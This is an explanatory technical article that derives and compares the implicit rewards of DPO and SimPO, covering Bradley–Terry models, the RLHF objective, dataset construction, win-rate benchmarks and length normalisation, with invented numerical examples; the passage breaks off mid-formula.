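# Implicit rewards in DPO and SimPO, and how to compare preference-learning methods fairly

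## Background on preference pairs and response probabilities

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and simple preference optimisation (SimPO) train a language model on examples of better and worse responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, and *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) proposed SimPO as a simpler alternative. Both methods grade a response using the probabilities that the language model itself assigns to it, without training a separate grading model. This grade is called the implicit reward, and training adjusts the language model so that the better response tends to get the higher grade.

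Researchers can count how often a model gives the better response in a pair the higher reward, and publish the count as a percentage. But DPO and SimPO calculate reward differently. DPO's reward is the rise in a response's total log probability over its value in an earlier, frozen model, while SimPO's is the response's average log probability per token. Suppose a DPO-trained model gives the better response the higher reward in 70 pairs out of 100, and a SimPO-trained model does so in 75. Whether the second model has learned the preferences better, and whether we can infer anything about one percentage from the other, depends on what the probability of a response is and where the pairs come from.

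### From tokens to whole responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Given the prompt and any text after it, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

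The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, each one conditional on everything before it. Write x for the prompt, y for a response with tokens y₁ to y_T, and π_θ for the language model in training, which the field calls the policy. Then

π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y₁ | x) × π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

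log π_θ(y | x) = log π_θ(y₁ | x) + log π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π_θ(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

The summed log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the tokens before it. Dividing this sum by T, the number of tokens, gives the average log probability. No probability exceeds one, so every term is zero or negative, and values nearer zero mean more probable text. Summing logs also avoids multiplying several hundred probabilities together, which soon produces a number too small for a computer to store accurately.

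An example is the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with the response "It is Paris". The probabilities for the three words and for the marker that ends the response are invented.

| Token | Probability | Natural log |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Paris | 0.9 | −0.11 |
| end marker | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Whole response | 0.18 (product) | −1.71 (sum) |

The average is −1.71 divided by 4, or −0.43, which is what the response would score if every token had probability 0.65.

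A longer answer, "The capital of France is Paris.", has eight tokens with the full stop and the end marker. Suppose its first token has probability 0.3 and each of the other seven has 0.9. Its summed log probability is then −1.94 and its average is −0.24. The short answer has the higher sum, but the long one has the higher average. Both calculations are correct, but the sum measures how likely the model is to produce exactly this response, while the average measures how predictable the response is token by token.

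The gap is much wider for real responses. Those in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, average 305 tokens (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023, *UltraFeedback*). At an average log probability of −0.43 per token, a response of that length has a summed log probability of about −131, or a probability of around 10⁻⁵⁷. Ten more tokens with the same average would lower the sum by another 4.3 and leave the average unchanged. In preference data, the preferred responses tend to be longer, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) points out that length alone can then lower their probability.

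### Decoding

A decoding method uses the token probabilities to choose the text. The most direct method is sampling, which draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, appends it and repeats. Aboulalaâ shows that this yields whole responses with exactly the probabilities in the product formula. Temperature changes the token probabilities before each draw. Dividing all logits by a temperature below 1 makes the likely tokens likelier, and dividing by one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Deployed chat systems usually also restrict sampling to the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold, such as 0.9. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced this last method as nucleus sampling.

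Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it involves no chance. It can still miss the most probable whole response, because a less likely first token sometimes leads to very likely ones later. Beam search instead keeps a fixed number of the best partial responses at each step, extends each by one token, and keeps the best of the results. It ranks candidates by summed log probability or, more often, by that sum divided by some power of the length. When the power is one, the result is the average log probability per token.

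One weakness of the undivided sum of log probabilities as a search target is that each added token lowers it or leaves it unchanged. When Holtzman and colleagues ran beam search with 64 or more candidates on two of the larger GPT-2 models, the search favoured stopping immediately. With 32 candidates, GPT-2 Large kept repeating the name of a Mexican university. Beam search does better when the input largely determines the output, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites good results for it on translation with Llama 2 models. Aboulalaâ reports that developers had largely abandoned it for chat by 2026.

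### Where preference pairs come from

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l (w for winning, l for losing). In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a language model writes two responses to a prompt and a person picks the better one. Annotators may also rate how strongly they prefer it on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that developers generally reduce the rating to better or worse before training. According to Chen and colleagues, most public datasets rely on a single rater or release only the aggregate verdict, so a narrow majority and a unanimous one look the same in the data. Lambert also stresses that a chosen response need only be better than the alternative shown beside it, and both may be wrong.

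Much of the research on DPO and SimPO uses pairs that no person labelled. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and drew four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 down to Pythia-12B. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The common "binarized" version turns these scores into pairs by taking the highest-scoring response as preferred and one of the other three, chosen at random, as dispreferred. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports that this version has 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. Because the dispreferred response is chosen at random, the difference in quality within a pair ranges from very large to almost none.

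Meng and colleagues used UltraFeedback for half of their experiments. For the rest, they kept only its prompts, sampled five new responses per prompt at temperature 0.8 from the model they were about to train, and graded the responses with PairRM, a small scoring model. The highest-graded response became y_w and the lowest-graded became y_l.

Accuracy on such pairs therefore measures agreement with GPT-4 or PairRM, and agreement with people only to the extent that those graders agree with people. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes training on UltraFeedback as distillation from stronger models, as opposed to learning from human feedback. Cui and colleagues trained a grader on UltraFeedback alone and tested it on four datasets with human labels, where it picked the human choice in 66.8% of pairs on average. Guessing would give 50%, and 100%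 is not a realistic target because people disagree with one another. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) put the ceiling on two older human-labelled test sets at 60 to 70%. That ceiling is only approximate, because another of Cui and colleagues' graders, with human-labelled data added to its training, reached 74.0% on one of the two. A few points of accuracy near that level may reflect noise in the labels as much as anything the model has learned.

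### Reward models and the RLHF objective

Before preference training, developers normally do supervised fine-tuning. They collect good responses and train the model to raise the log probability of each token in them. They usually keep a frozen copy of the resulting model as the reference model, π_ref, and measure later changes against it.

The next ingredient is a rule that connects rewards to choices. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the two rewards:

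P(y_w beats y_l | x) = exp r(x, y_w) / [exp r(x, y_w) + exp r(x, y_l)] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so a reward has no meaningful zero, and comparing the rewards of responses to different prompts is risky. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation to a messier process, and makes no claim that human values really are single numbers.

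In the classical method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit this rule with a separate reward model. They take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs one number in place of token probabilities, and train it to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the preference pairs. A pair with equal rewards contributes 0.69 to this loss. A pair in the right order with a lead of 2 contributes 0.13, and the same gap in the wrong order costs 2.13. The loss thus depends on the size of the gap, whereas accuracy registers only its sign.

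With the reward model in hand, RLHF trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The first term is the expected reward. The policy samples responses to prompts from the dataset, the reward model scores them, and training raises the mean score. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence here is the average of log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are improbable under the reference model. The factor β sets the weight of the penalty, and a large β keeps the policy near its starting point. If β is 0.1 and the divergence is 5, the penalty is 0.5, so moving away from the reference model improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward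 by more than 0.5.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a policy that strays too far from that data will get high but unreliable scores. Without the penalty, the policy may also produce only a handful of high-scoring answers.

DPO is designed to optimize this same objective without a separate reward model or sampling. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces r with its own implicit reward. SimPO also replaces r with an implicit reward, but it adds a target margin between the two responses' rewards and doesn't use a reference model during training.

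### Win rates

A win rate evaluates responses that the trained model generates, whereas accuracy on preference pairs is measured on existing responses, often from other models. To measure a win rate, an evaluator gives the trained model and a baseline model the same fixed list of prompts, and a third model judges their answers against each other. Comparisons of DPO with SimPO rely mostly on two such benchmarks.

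AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. For each prompt, the judge outputs a probability that the new model's answer is better, and the win rate is the mean of these probabilities. The judge clearly favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be as detailed as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they prompted it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%.

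The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the effect of answer length on the judge's verdicts. It uses a logistic regression that predicts those verdicts from three terms: which model wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the baseline's, and how hard the prompt is. Setting the length term to zero and recomputing the win rate gives an estimate of what the judge would have preferred had the two answers been equally long. With this correction, the detailed and concise versions of the same model scored 51.6% and 41.9%, so the correction reduces the effect of length without removing it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covers 38 models, and the improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it is suggestive at best.

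*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, mostly technical problems that users had put to Chatbot Arena. Meng and colleagues used an early GPT-4 as the baseline and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge writes its own solution first and then rates its preference on a five-point scale, so that large losses count for more than narrow ones. It compares each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any bias towards the first position, which makes 1,000 judgements per model. A Bradley–Terry fit turns these judgements into a win rate. In this fit, a whole model takes the place of the single response used in reward modelling. The Arena-Hard figures that Meng and colleagues report are not corrected for length.

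Both benchmarks belong to what Lambert calls the early chat phase of evaluation, which was later replaced by tests of reasoning and tool use. A win rate on either one is evidence about how a GPT-4-era judge rates chat answers, and we can only assume that it reflects other abilities.

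## The reward implied by DPO

For any reward and reference model, an exact formula gives the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues solve this formula for the reward under which a given policy would be optimal, and this is DPO's implicit reward.

### The optimal policy for a given reward

Fix a prompt x and a reward r. For that prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

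E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

where y is a response sampled from π. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of

E[log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm. The expression then compares π(y | x) with the product π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). These products are positive, but they do not generally add up to one. Their total is the partition function,

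Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

and dividing each product by it gives a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, only when π = π*. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

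Here is an invented prompt with only three possible responses and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Product | Optimal probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| C | 0.20 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 |

The products add up to 2.79, which is Z(x). The last column is the logarithm of the ratio of the optimal probability to the reference probability. B loses a little probability despite its positive reward because C's reward is higher.

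Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, because it is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 10¹²²⁰ possible responses of 305 tokens. RLHF avoids computing Z(x) by sampling responses and improving the policy gradually.

### From the policy back to the reward

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log (π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

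In the example, log Z(x) is 1.03, so response C has reward 0.97 + 1.03 = 2, as it should. The formula still contains the intractable Z(x), but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log (π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x))

The last step is to put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* and fit it with the loss that RLHF uses for its reward model:

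L_DPO = −E[log σ(β log (π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))]

The average runs over the preference pairs, and each pair requires only the probabilities of two existing responses under two models.

Training normally starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log ratio is zero and every pair contributes 0.69 to the loss. Each gradient step pushes the log probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, with a strength of β times σ(r̂(x, y_l) − r̂(x, y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward. The σ factor starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.18 when the preferred response's implicit reward is 1.5 higher than the other's, and rises to 0.82 when it is 1.5 lower, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor and weighted every pair equally, the model's text degenerated.

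### A log ratio, not an average

It is easy to confuse DPO's reward with the average log probability of a response, but the two have little in common. DPO's reward is

r̂(x, y) = β [log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

Both terms in the brackets are log probabilities summed over tokens, so the log ratio is also a sum over tokens. Each token contributes its log probability under the trained model minus its log probability under the reference model. DPO does not divide this sum by the number of tokens, though a later variant, length-normalised DPO, does. SimPO uses the average log probability as its reward.

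DPO's reward and the average log probability can rank the same answers differently. In the example about the capital of France, suppose a DPO-trained policy gives "It is Paris" a summed log probability of −1.71 and the longer answer −1.94, while the reference model gives them −2.01 and −1.84. The log ratios are then 0.30 and −0.10, so with β = 0.1 the rewards are 0.03 and −0.01. The short answer has the higher reward, but the long one has the higher average log probability, at −0.24 against −0.43. A different reference model could reverse the order of the rewards for the same policy.

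A DPO reward therefore measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, a reward of 1 means the response is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as under the reference model, though it may still be extremely improbable.

### What preferences cannot determine

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards predict the same Bradley–Terry preferences and lead to the same optimal policy. They also prove that, if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each family of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log (π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the family gives this one. Limiting DPO to rewards of this form therefore doesn't rule out any set of Bradley–Terry preferences or any optimal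 policy.

But it does discard any information about how rewards compare across prompts. If we add 8 to all three rewards in the table, C is worth 10 instead of 2, yet the optimal policy is the same and C's implicit reward is still 0.97. The implicit reward also depends on the reference model. For a second prompt, the reference model might already give probability 0.9 to a response with reward 2 and 0.1 to one with reward 0. The optimal policy would then raise the better response only to 0.985, so its implicit reward would be 0.09. C also had a true reward of 2, but its implicit reward is about ten times as high because the reference model seldom produced it. A low DPO reward can therefore mean either that the response is poor or that the reference model was already good at this prompt.

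Implicit rewards can be compared across any responses to the same prompt, not just the two in a training pair. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this to build new training data in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*. They sample several responses to a prompt from a DPO-trained model, rank them by implicit reward, and use the highest and lowest as a new preference pair.

As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains, any policy is the optimum of the RLHF objective for its own implicit reward, as long as it gives zero probability to every response that has zero probability under the reference model. This holds even for a badly trained policy, so the implicit reward need not reflect what people prefer. Whether it does depends on the data and the training.

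### How the preferred response can lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. The table below gives an invented reference model and two policies that DPO might produce from it, again with β = 1.

| | Preferred response | Dispreferred response | All other responses | Difference in log ratios | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.69 |
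| Policy 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| Policy 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 1.61 | 0.18 |

Both policies make the preferred response five times as probable as the dispreferred one, so they have the same loss. But Policy 2 has halved the preferred response's probability and now gives some third answer 88% of the time, and we can't tell from this pair whether that answer is any good.

The probability of a preferred response of realistic length can fall sharply during DPO training. Suppose its summed log probability goes from −120 to −130, while that of the dispreferred response goes from −125 to −150. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward of the preferred response is then 1.5 higher than that of the dispreferred one, and the loss drops to 0.20. This is a clear success by DPO's measure, even though the preferred response has become about 22,000 times less probable.

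*Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that pushing the dispreferred response's probability towards zero drives the DPO loss to its minimum, whatever happens to the preferred response's probability. The dispreferred response's probability can always get closer to zero, whereas the preferred response's probability cannot exceed one.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, tracked the effect response by response. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, for four passes through the data. Of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in every later pass. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the starting model. The DPO model's win rate was 51.8% after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

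It is unclear whether the falling probabilities made the summaries worse. Pipano and colleagues also trained a model with a modified loss that penalises such falls more heavily. After one pass, the preferred summaries had lost less probability under the modified loss than under DPO, but the modified loss had a win rate of 50.8%, no better than DPO's. A moderate fall therefore seems to be harmless if the probability moves to other good answers. Over four passes, however, the modified loss held its win rate at about 51%, which suggests that the larger falls matter, or at least that the same change prevents both the larger falls and the worse summaries. These win rates come from one model and one dataset, with a β of only 0.01.

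One explanation for why both probabilities fall, given in *DPO-Shift* (2025), is that the two responses in a pair often share much of their content, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. An experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is consistent with this. One gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response and lowered that of the dispreferred one, with almost no effect on an unrelated response. However, it also raised the probability of lightly edited versions of the preferred response. With thousands of pairs, such side effects from one example can counteract the training on another. The analysis in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests that the lost probability goes to outputs that were already probable before training.

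### The premises of the derivation

None of this contradicts the derivation, which guarantees RLHF's optimal policy only if three premises hold: preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data determine the reward differences between all responses, and the policy can represent the optimum.

The Bradley–Terry premise requires more than consistent preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time. Each percentage corresponds to a reward difference of 1, so A's reward must exceed C's by 2, and people must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 75% of the time, the ranking A, B, C is still consistent, but no set of rewards fits all three percentages.

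Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this misfit in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They convert the preference percentages to log odds, which equal the reward differences under Bradley–Terry, and add them around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. The total would be zero under Bradley–Terry, but here it is 1 + 1 − 1.1 = 0.9. Their triangle-curl is the average of the squared total over random triples of responses. If the triangle-curl is above zero and no preference is close to certain, DPO's loss stays above the ideal by at least a fixed amount, however large the network.

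That does not necessarily reduce accuracy. In the example, the least-squares fit puts A 0.7 ahead of B and B 0.7 ahead of C. The predicted percentages are off, but every pair is in the right order. Circular preferences would be a worse problem, since any set of rewards would get at least one pair wrong. Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl in real data to future work, so we can't tell from their theorem how large the error is in practice.

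Another known violation matters less for DPO as it is normally used, with pairs of responses. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) considers choices among more than two responses, for which the Bradley–Terry model has a standard extension. If "dog" and "cat" are equally popular answers to a question about pets, adding "feline" as a third option should leave the share for "dog" at one half. The extended model reduces it to a third because it treats "feline" as a new competitor rather than a synonym of "cat". In the paper's simulations, 60% of people preferred one type of message, and the starting model mostly wrote messages of that type. These messages split the majority's vote in every larger choice set, so DPO trained on such sets learned to write what the minority wanted. When trained on pairs, it learned the majority's preference correctly.

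The premise about the data is more clearly false, because a dataset like UltraFeedback supplies only one pair of responses per prompt, out of more than anyone could list. Comparisons between all the responses would fix the ratio of any two probabilities under the optimal policy, and therefore the probabilities themselves, since they add up to one. Policy 2 in the table above could then look optimal only if its third answer really deserved 88%. Each pair also has only one verdict, so the winner's observed win rate is 100%. That corresponds to an infinite reward difference, so a flexible enough policy can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap forever.

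Pipano and colleagues alter the RLHF objective so that its penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the responses in the dataset. They show that the altered objective leads to exactly the same DPO loss but has very different optimal policies. If some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, an optimal policy gives every response in the dataset, preferred or not, at most 37% of its probability under the reference model. Minimising DPO's loss is therefore compatible with an objective that nobody would choose. The result does not show that gradient descent will find such a policy.

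### When the policy cannot express the reward

The derivation assumes the policy can assign any probability to any response. A real model has a fixed number of parameters, and changing one alters the probabilities of many responses. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) analyzes DPO under this restriction, assuming that preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly and that data is unlimited.

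The rewards that a model can express as β log (π_θ/π_ref) form a surface in the much larger space of all possible rewards. If the true reward lies on this surface, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, DPO finds it and arrives at the same policy as RLHF. Otherwise it finds the point on the surface that minimises

Σ n(x, y, y′) · KL(p*(y beats y′) ‖ p_θ(y beats y′))

Here p* is the true probability that y beats y′, p_θ is the probability predicted by the implicit reward, and n(x, y, y′) is the number of times the dataset compares the two. DPO thus projects the true reward onto the surface, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs. The same preferences can produce a different policy if the mix of comparisons changes.

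The example has three responses, best, middle and worst, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^−θ for the best response, e^θ for the middle one and 1 for the worst. It can therefore raise the middle response's probability relative to the worst only by lowering the probability of the best. The table shows the result of DPO with β = 10.

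| Policy | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons middle against worst | 0.301 | 0.367 | 0.332 | 0.968 |
| DPO, almost all comparisons middle against best | 0.350 | 0.317 | 0.333 | 1.017 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that the middle response beats the worst, but in doing so makes the middle response more probable than the best. The expected reward is lower than before training. RLHF with the correct reward ends up close to the last row whatever the mix of comparisons. DPO goes in the wrong direction in this example once comparisons of middle against worst are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other two kinds.

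This is more serious than the falling probabilities above, since the best response loses probability while a worse one gains it, even with perfect data. But the comparison favors RLHF by giving it the true reward, which in practice it has to learn with a limited model of its own. The general analysis also holds only for large β, where the policy stays close to the reference model, and practitioners tend to use values of 0.1 or less. The example also has only one parameter. A model with billions of them can probably fit almost any set of reward differences on 61,100 training pairs, so for such models the shortage of data may matter more than the shape of the surface.

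The proposed repair, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number, δ, and adds it to the implicit reward in the loss. Left free, these numbers could absorb all the preferences and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore restrict them to changes in reward that would leave RLHF's optimal policy where it is, at least for small moves away from the reference model. In the example, the rewards for best, middle and worst split as follows:

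(2, 1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy can express the first part, which favours the best response. The second part goes into δ, which the developers discard after training. For large models, AuxDPO enforces the restriction only approximately, through a penalty computed on each batch.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of them correctly before preference training. After training on UltraFeedback, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained it on part of MMLU-Pro itself, with right answers as preferred responses and wrong ones as dispreferred, it scored 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These gains alone don't establish the diagnosis, because AuxDPO's extra number for each response could help in other ways, such as by absorbing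 wrong labels. Better evidence comes from runs that trained only the last layer or a small set of added weights. AuxDPO had a marked advantage in those runs, as expected if the problem is that the policy has too little freedom.

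## The average log probability as SimPO's reward

SimPO keeps the form of DPO's loss but changes the reward inside it. Meng and colleagues drop the reference model and score a response by its average log probability under the policy, multiplied by a constant β:

r(x, y) = (β / |y|) log π_θ(y | x)

where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. DPO's reward is zero for every response at the start of training. SimPO's reward already differs between responses at that point, since some text is more predictable than other text under the starting model.

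The loss puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and subtracts a target margin γ:

L_SimPO = −E[log σ((β / |y_w|) log π_θ(y_w | x) − (β / |y_l|) log π_θ(y_l | x) − γ)]

In the example about the capital of France, "It is Paris" has an average log probability of −0.43 and the longer answer has −0.24. With β = 2, their rewards are −0.86 and −0.49. If the longer answer is the preferred one, its reward is 0.37 higher, but with a margin of γ = 1 the loss is still 1.06, because the difference is smaller than the margin. If the short answer is the preferred one, the loss is 1.60.

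A lead of exactly γ gives a loss of 0.69, the same as DPO's loss for two equal rewards. Training continues to push the two averages apart well beyond that lead, because the strength of each gradient step is proportional to σ(γ − lead). With γ = 1.6, this factor is 0.83 when the rewards are equal, 0.50 when the lead reaches 1.6, and still 0.17 at a lead of 3.2.

Meng and colleagues take the margin from work on classifiers, where a larger margin often improves performance on new data. They note that the same term is called home advantage in Bradley–Terry models. The analogy is loose, because a team is at home or away before the match starts, whereas SimPO always handicaps whichever response was preferred. With γ = 1.6 and equal rewards, the formula gives each response a 17% chance of beating the other, although the two chances should add up to 100%. So the margin is a training device and doesn't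 describe how people choose.

Dropping the reference model also reduces training time and memory use. In one setting, SimPO took about 20% less time and used about 10% less memory than a standard implementation of DPO. DPO can match the memory saving if developers compute the reference model's probabilities beforehand.

### Why SimPO divides by length

The simplest score without a reference model would be the summed log probability, but it puts long responses at a disadvantage. If a preferred response has 300 tokens and a dispreferred one has 200, both with an average log probability of −0.43, their sums are −129 and −86. To rank the preferred response higher, training has to make up the difference of 43 by raising its average above −0.29. This raises the typical token's probability from 0.65 to 0.75, even though the two responses were equally predictable per token at the start.

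Pairs whose preferred response is longer also dominate training on sums. With β = 0.05 and no margin, the deficit of 43 becomes a reward difference of 2.15, so the σ factor in the gradient is 0.90. If the 200-token response were preferred, it would start with a lead of 2.15 and the factor would be 0.10. Because the longer-preferred pairs have more influence, training on them makes long text more probable. Meng and colleagues argue that this overcompensation leads to degenerate output. With averages, the two responses in the example start with equal rewards, whichever is preferred.

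Averaging also changes the size of the updates. In DPO, every token of a response gets the same weight, so a 400-token response contributes twice as many terms to the gradient as a 200-token one. SimPO divides by length, so both responses get the same total weight, and each token of the longer one gets half the weight of a token in the shorter one.

*RRHF* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) trained on average log probabilities before SimPO did. Its method ranks several responses to each prompt using a reward model or human labels. The loss adds the difference between two responses' average log probabilities if the trained model puts them in the wrong order, and nothing otherwise. Yuan and colleagues left out a margin because the results were good without one and tuning it took time. They included ordinary fine-tuning on the best response, which SimPO omits. They also pointed out that the trained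 model can serve as a reward model, and they measured its accuracy as one.

*RainbowPO* (2024) traces SimPO's other components to two methods from the months before SimPO. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) had already dropped the reference model, though it summed token log probabilities instead of averaging them, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) had used length-normalised probabilities.

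### The scale of β and γ

Meng and colleagues tried β values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for DPO, and 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO. Most of this difference is in units rather than in how strongly the two methods separate responses, because DPO's β multiplies a sum over tokens and SimPO's multiplies an average. For two responses of 200 tokens each, β = 2 on an average is the same as β = 0.01 on a sum, because 2/200 = 0.01. At UltraFeedback's mean length of 305 tokens, β = 2 corresponds to 0.0066. No single conversion works when the two responses differ in length.

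In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) tuned β separately for each method, searching from 0.01 to 0.3 for DPO and from 0.3 to 3.0 for SimPO. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best values were 0.01 for DPO and 3.0 for SimPO. SimPO's value is 300 times larger, and 300 is close to the number of tokens in a typical UltraFeedback response.

In DPO's derivation, β also sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. SimPO has no such penalty, and β only scales the reward. A pair meets SimPO's target margin when the average log probability of the preferred response exceeds that of the dispreferred one by γ/β. The table gives this gap for the values that Meng and colleagues settled on. The last column converts it into how many times as high the geometric mean of the token probabilities must be in the preferred response as in the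 dispreferred one.

| Setting | β | γ | γ/β | Ratio of typical token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, later version | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.3 |

The Base settings start from models that Meng and colleagues fine-tuned themselves and use UltraFeedback's own pairs. The Instruct settings start from released chat models and use the PairRM-graded pairs. The later version replaced PairRM with a stronger grader, ArmoRM. That version has the largest γ in the table but requires a smaller gap in average log probability than three of the other settings, so γ is hard to interpret without β. Im and colleagues write the margin as βγ, so their γ is the gap itself and is not comparable with the values in the γ column.

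### Length normalisation with and without a reference model

Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO partly corrects for length already, through its reference model. Separating the policy's part of DPO's reward difference from the reference model's part shows how. The expression inside σ is

β [log π_θ(y_w | x) − log π_θ(y_l | x)] − γ_ref

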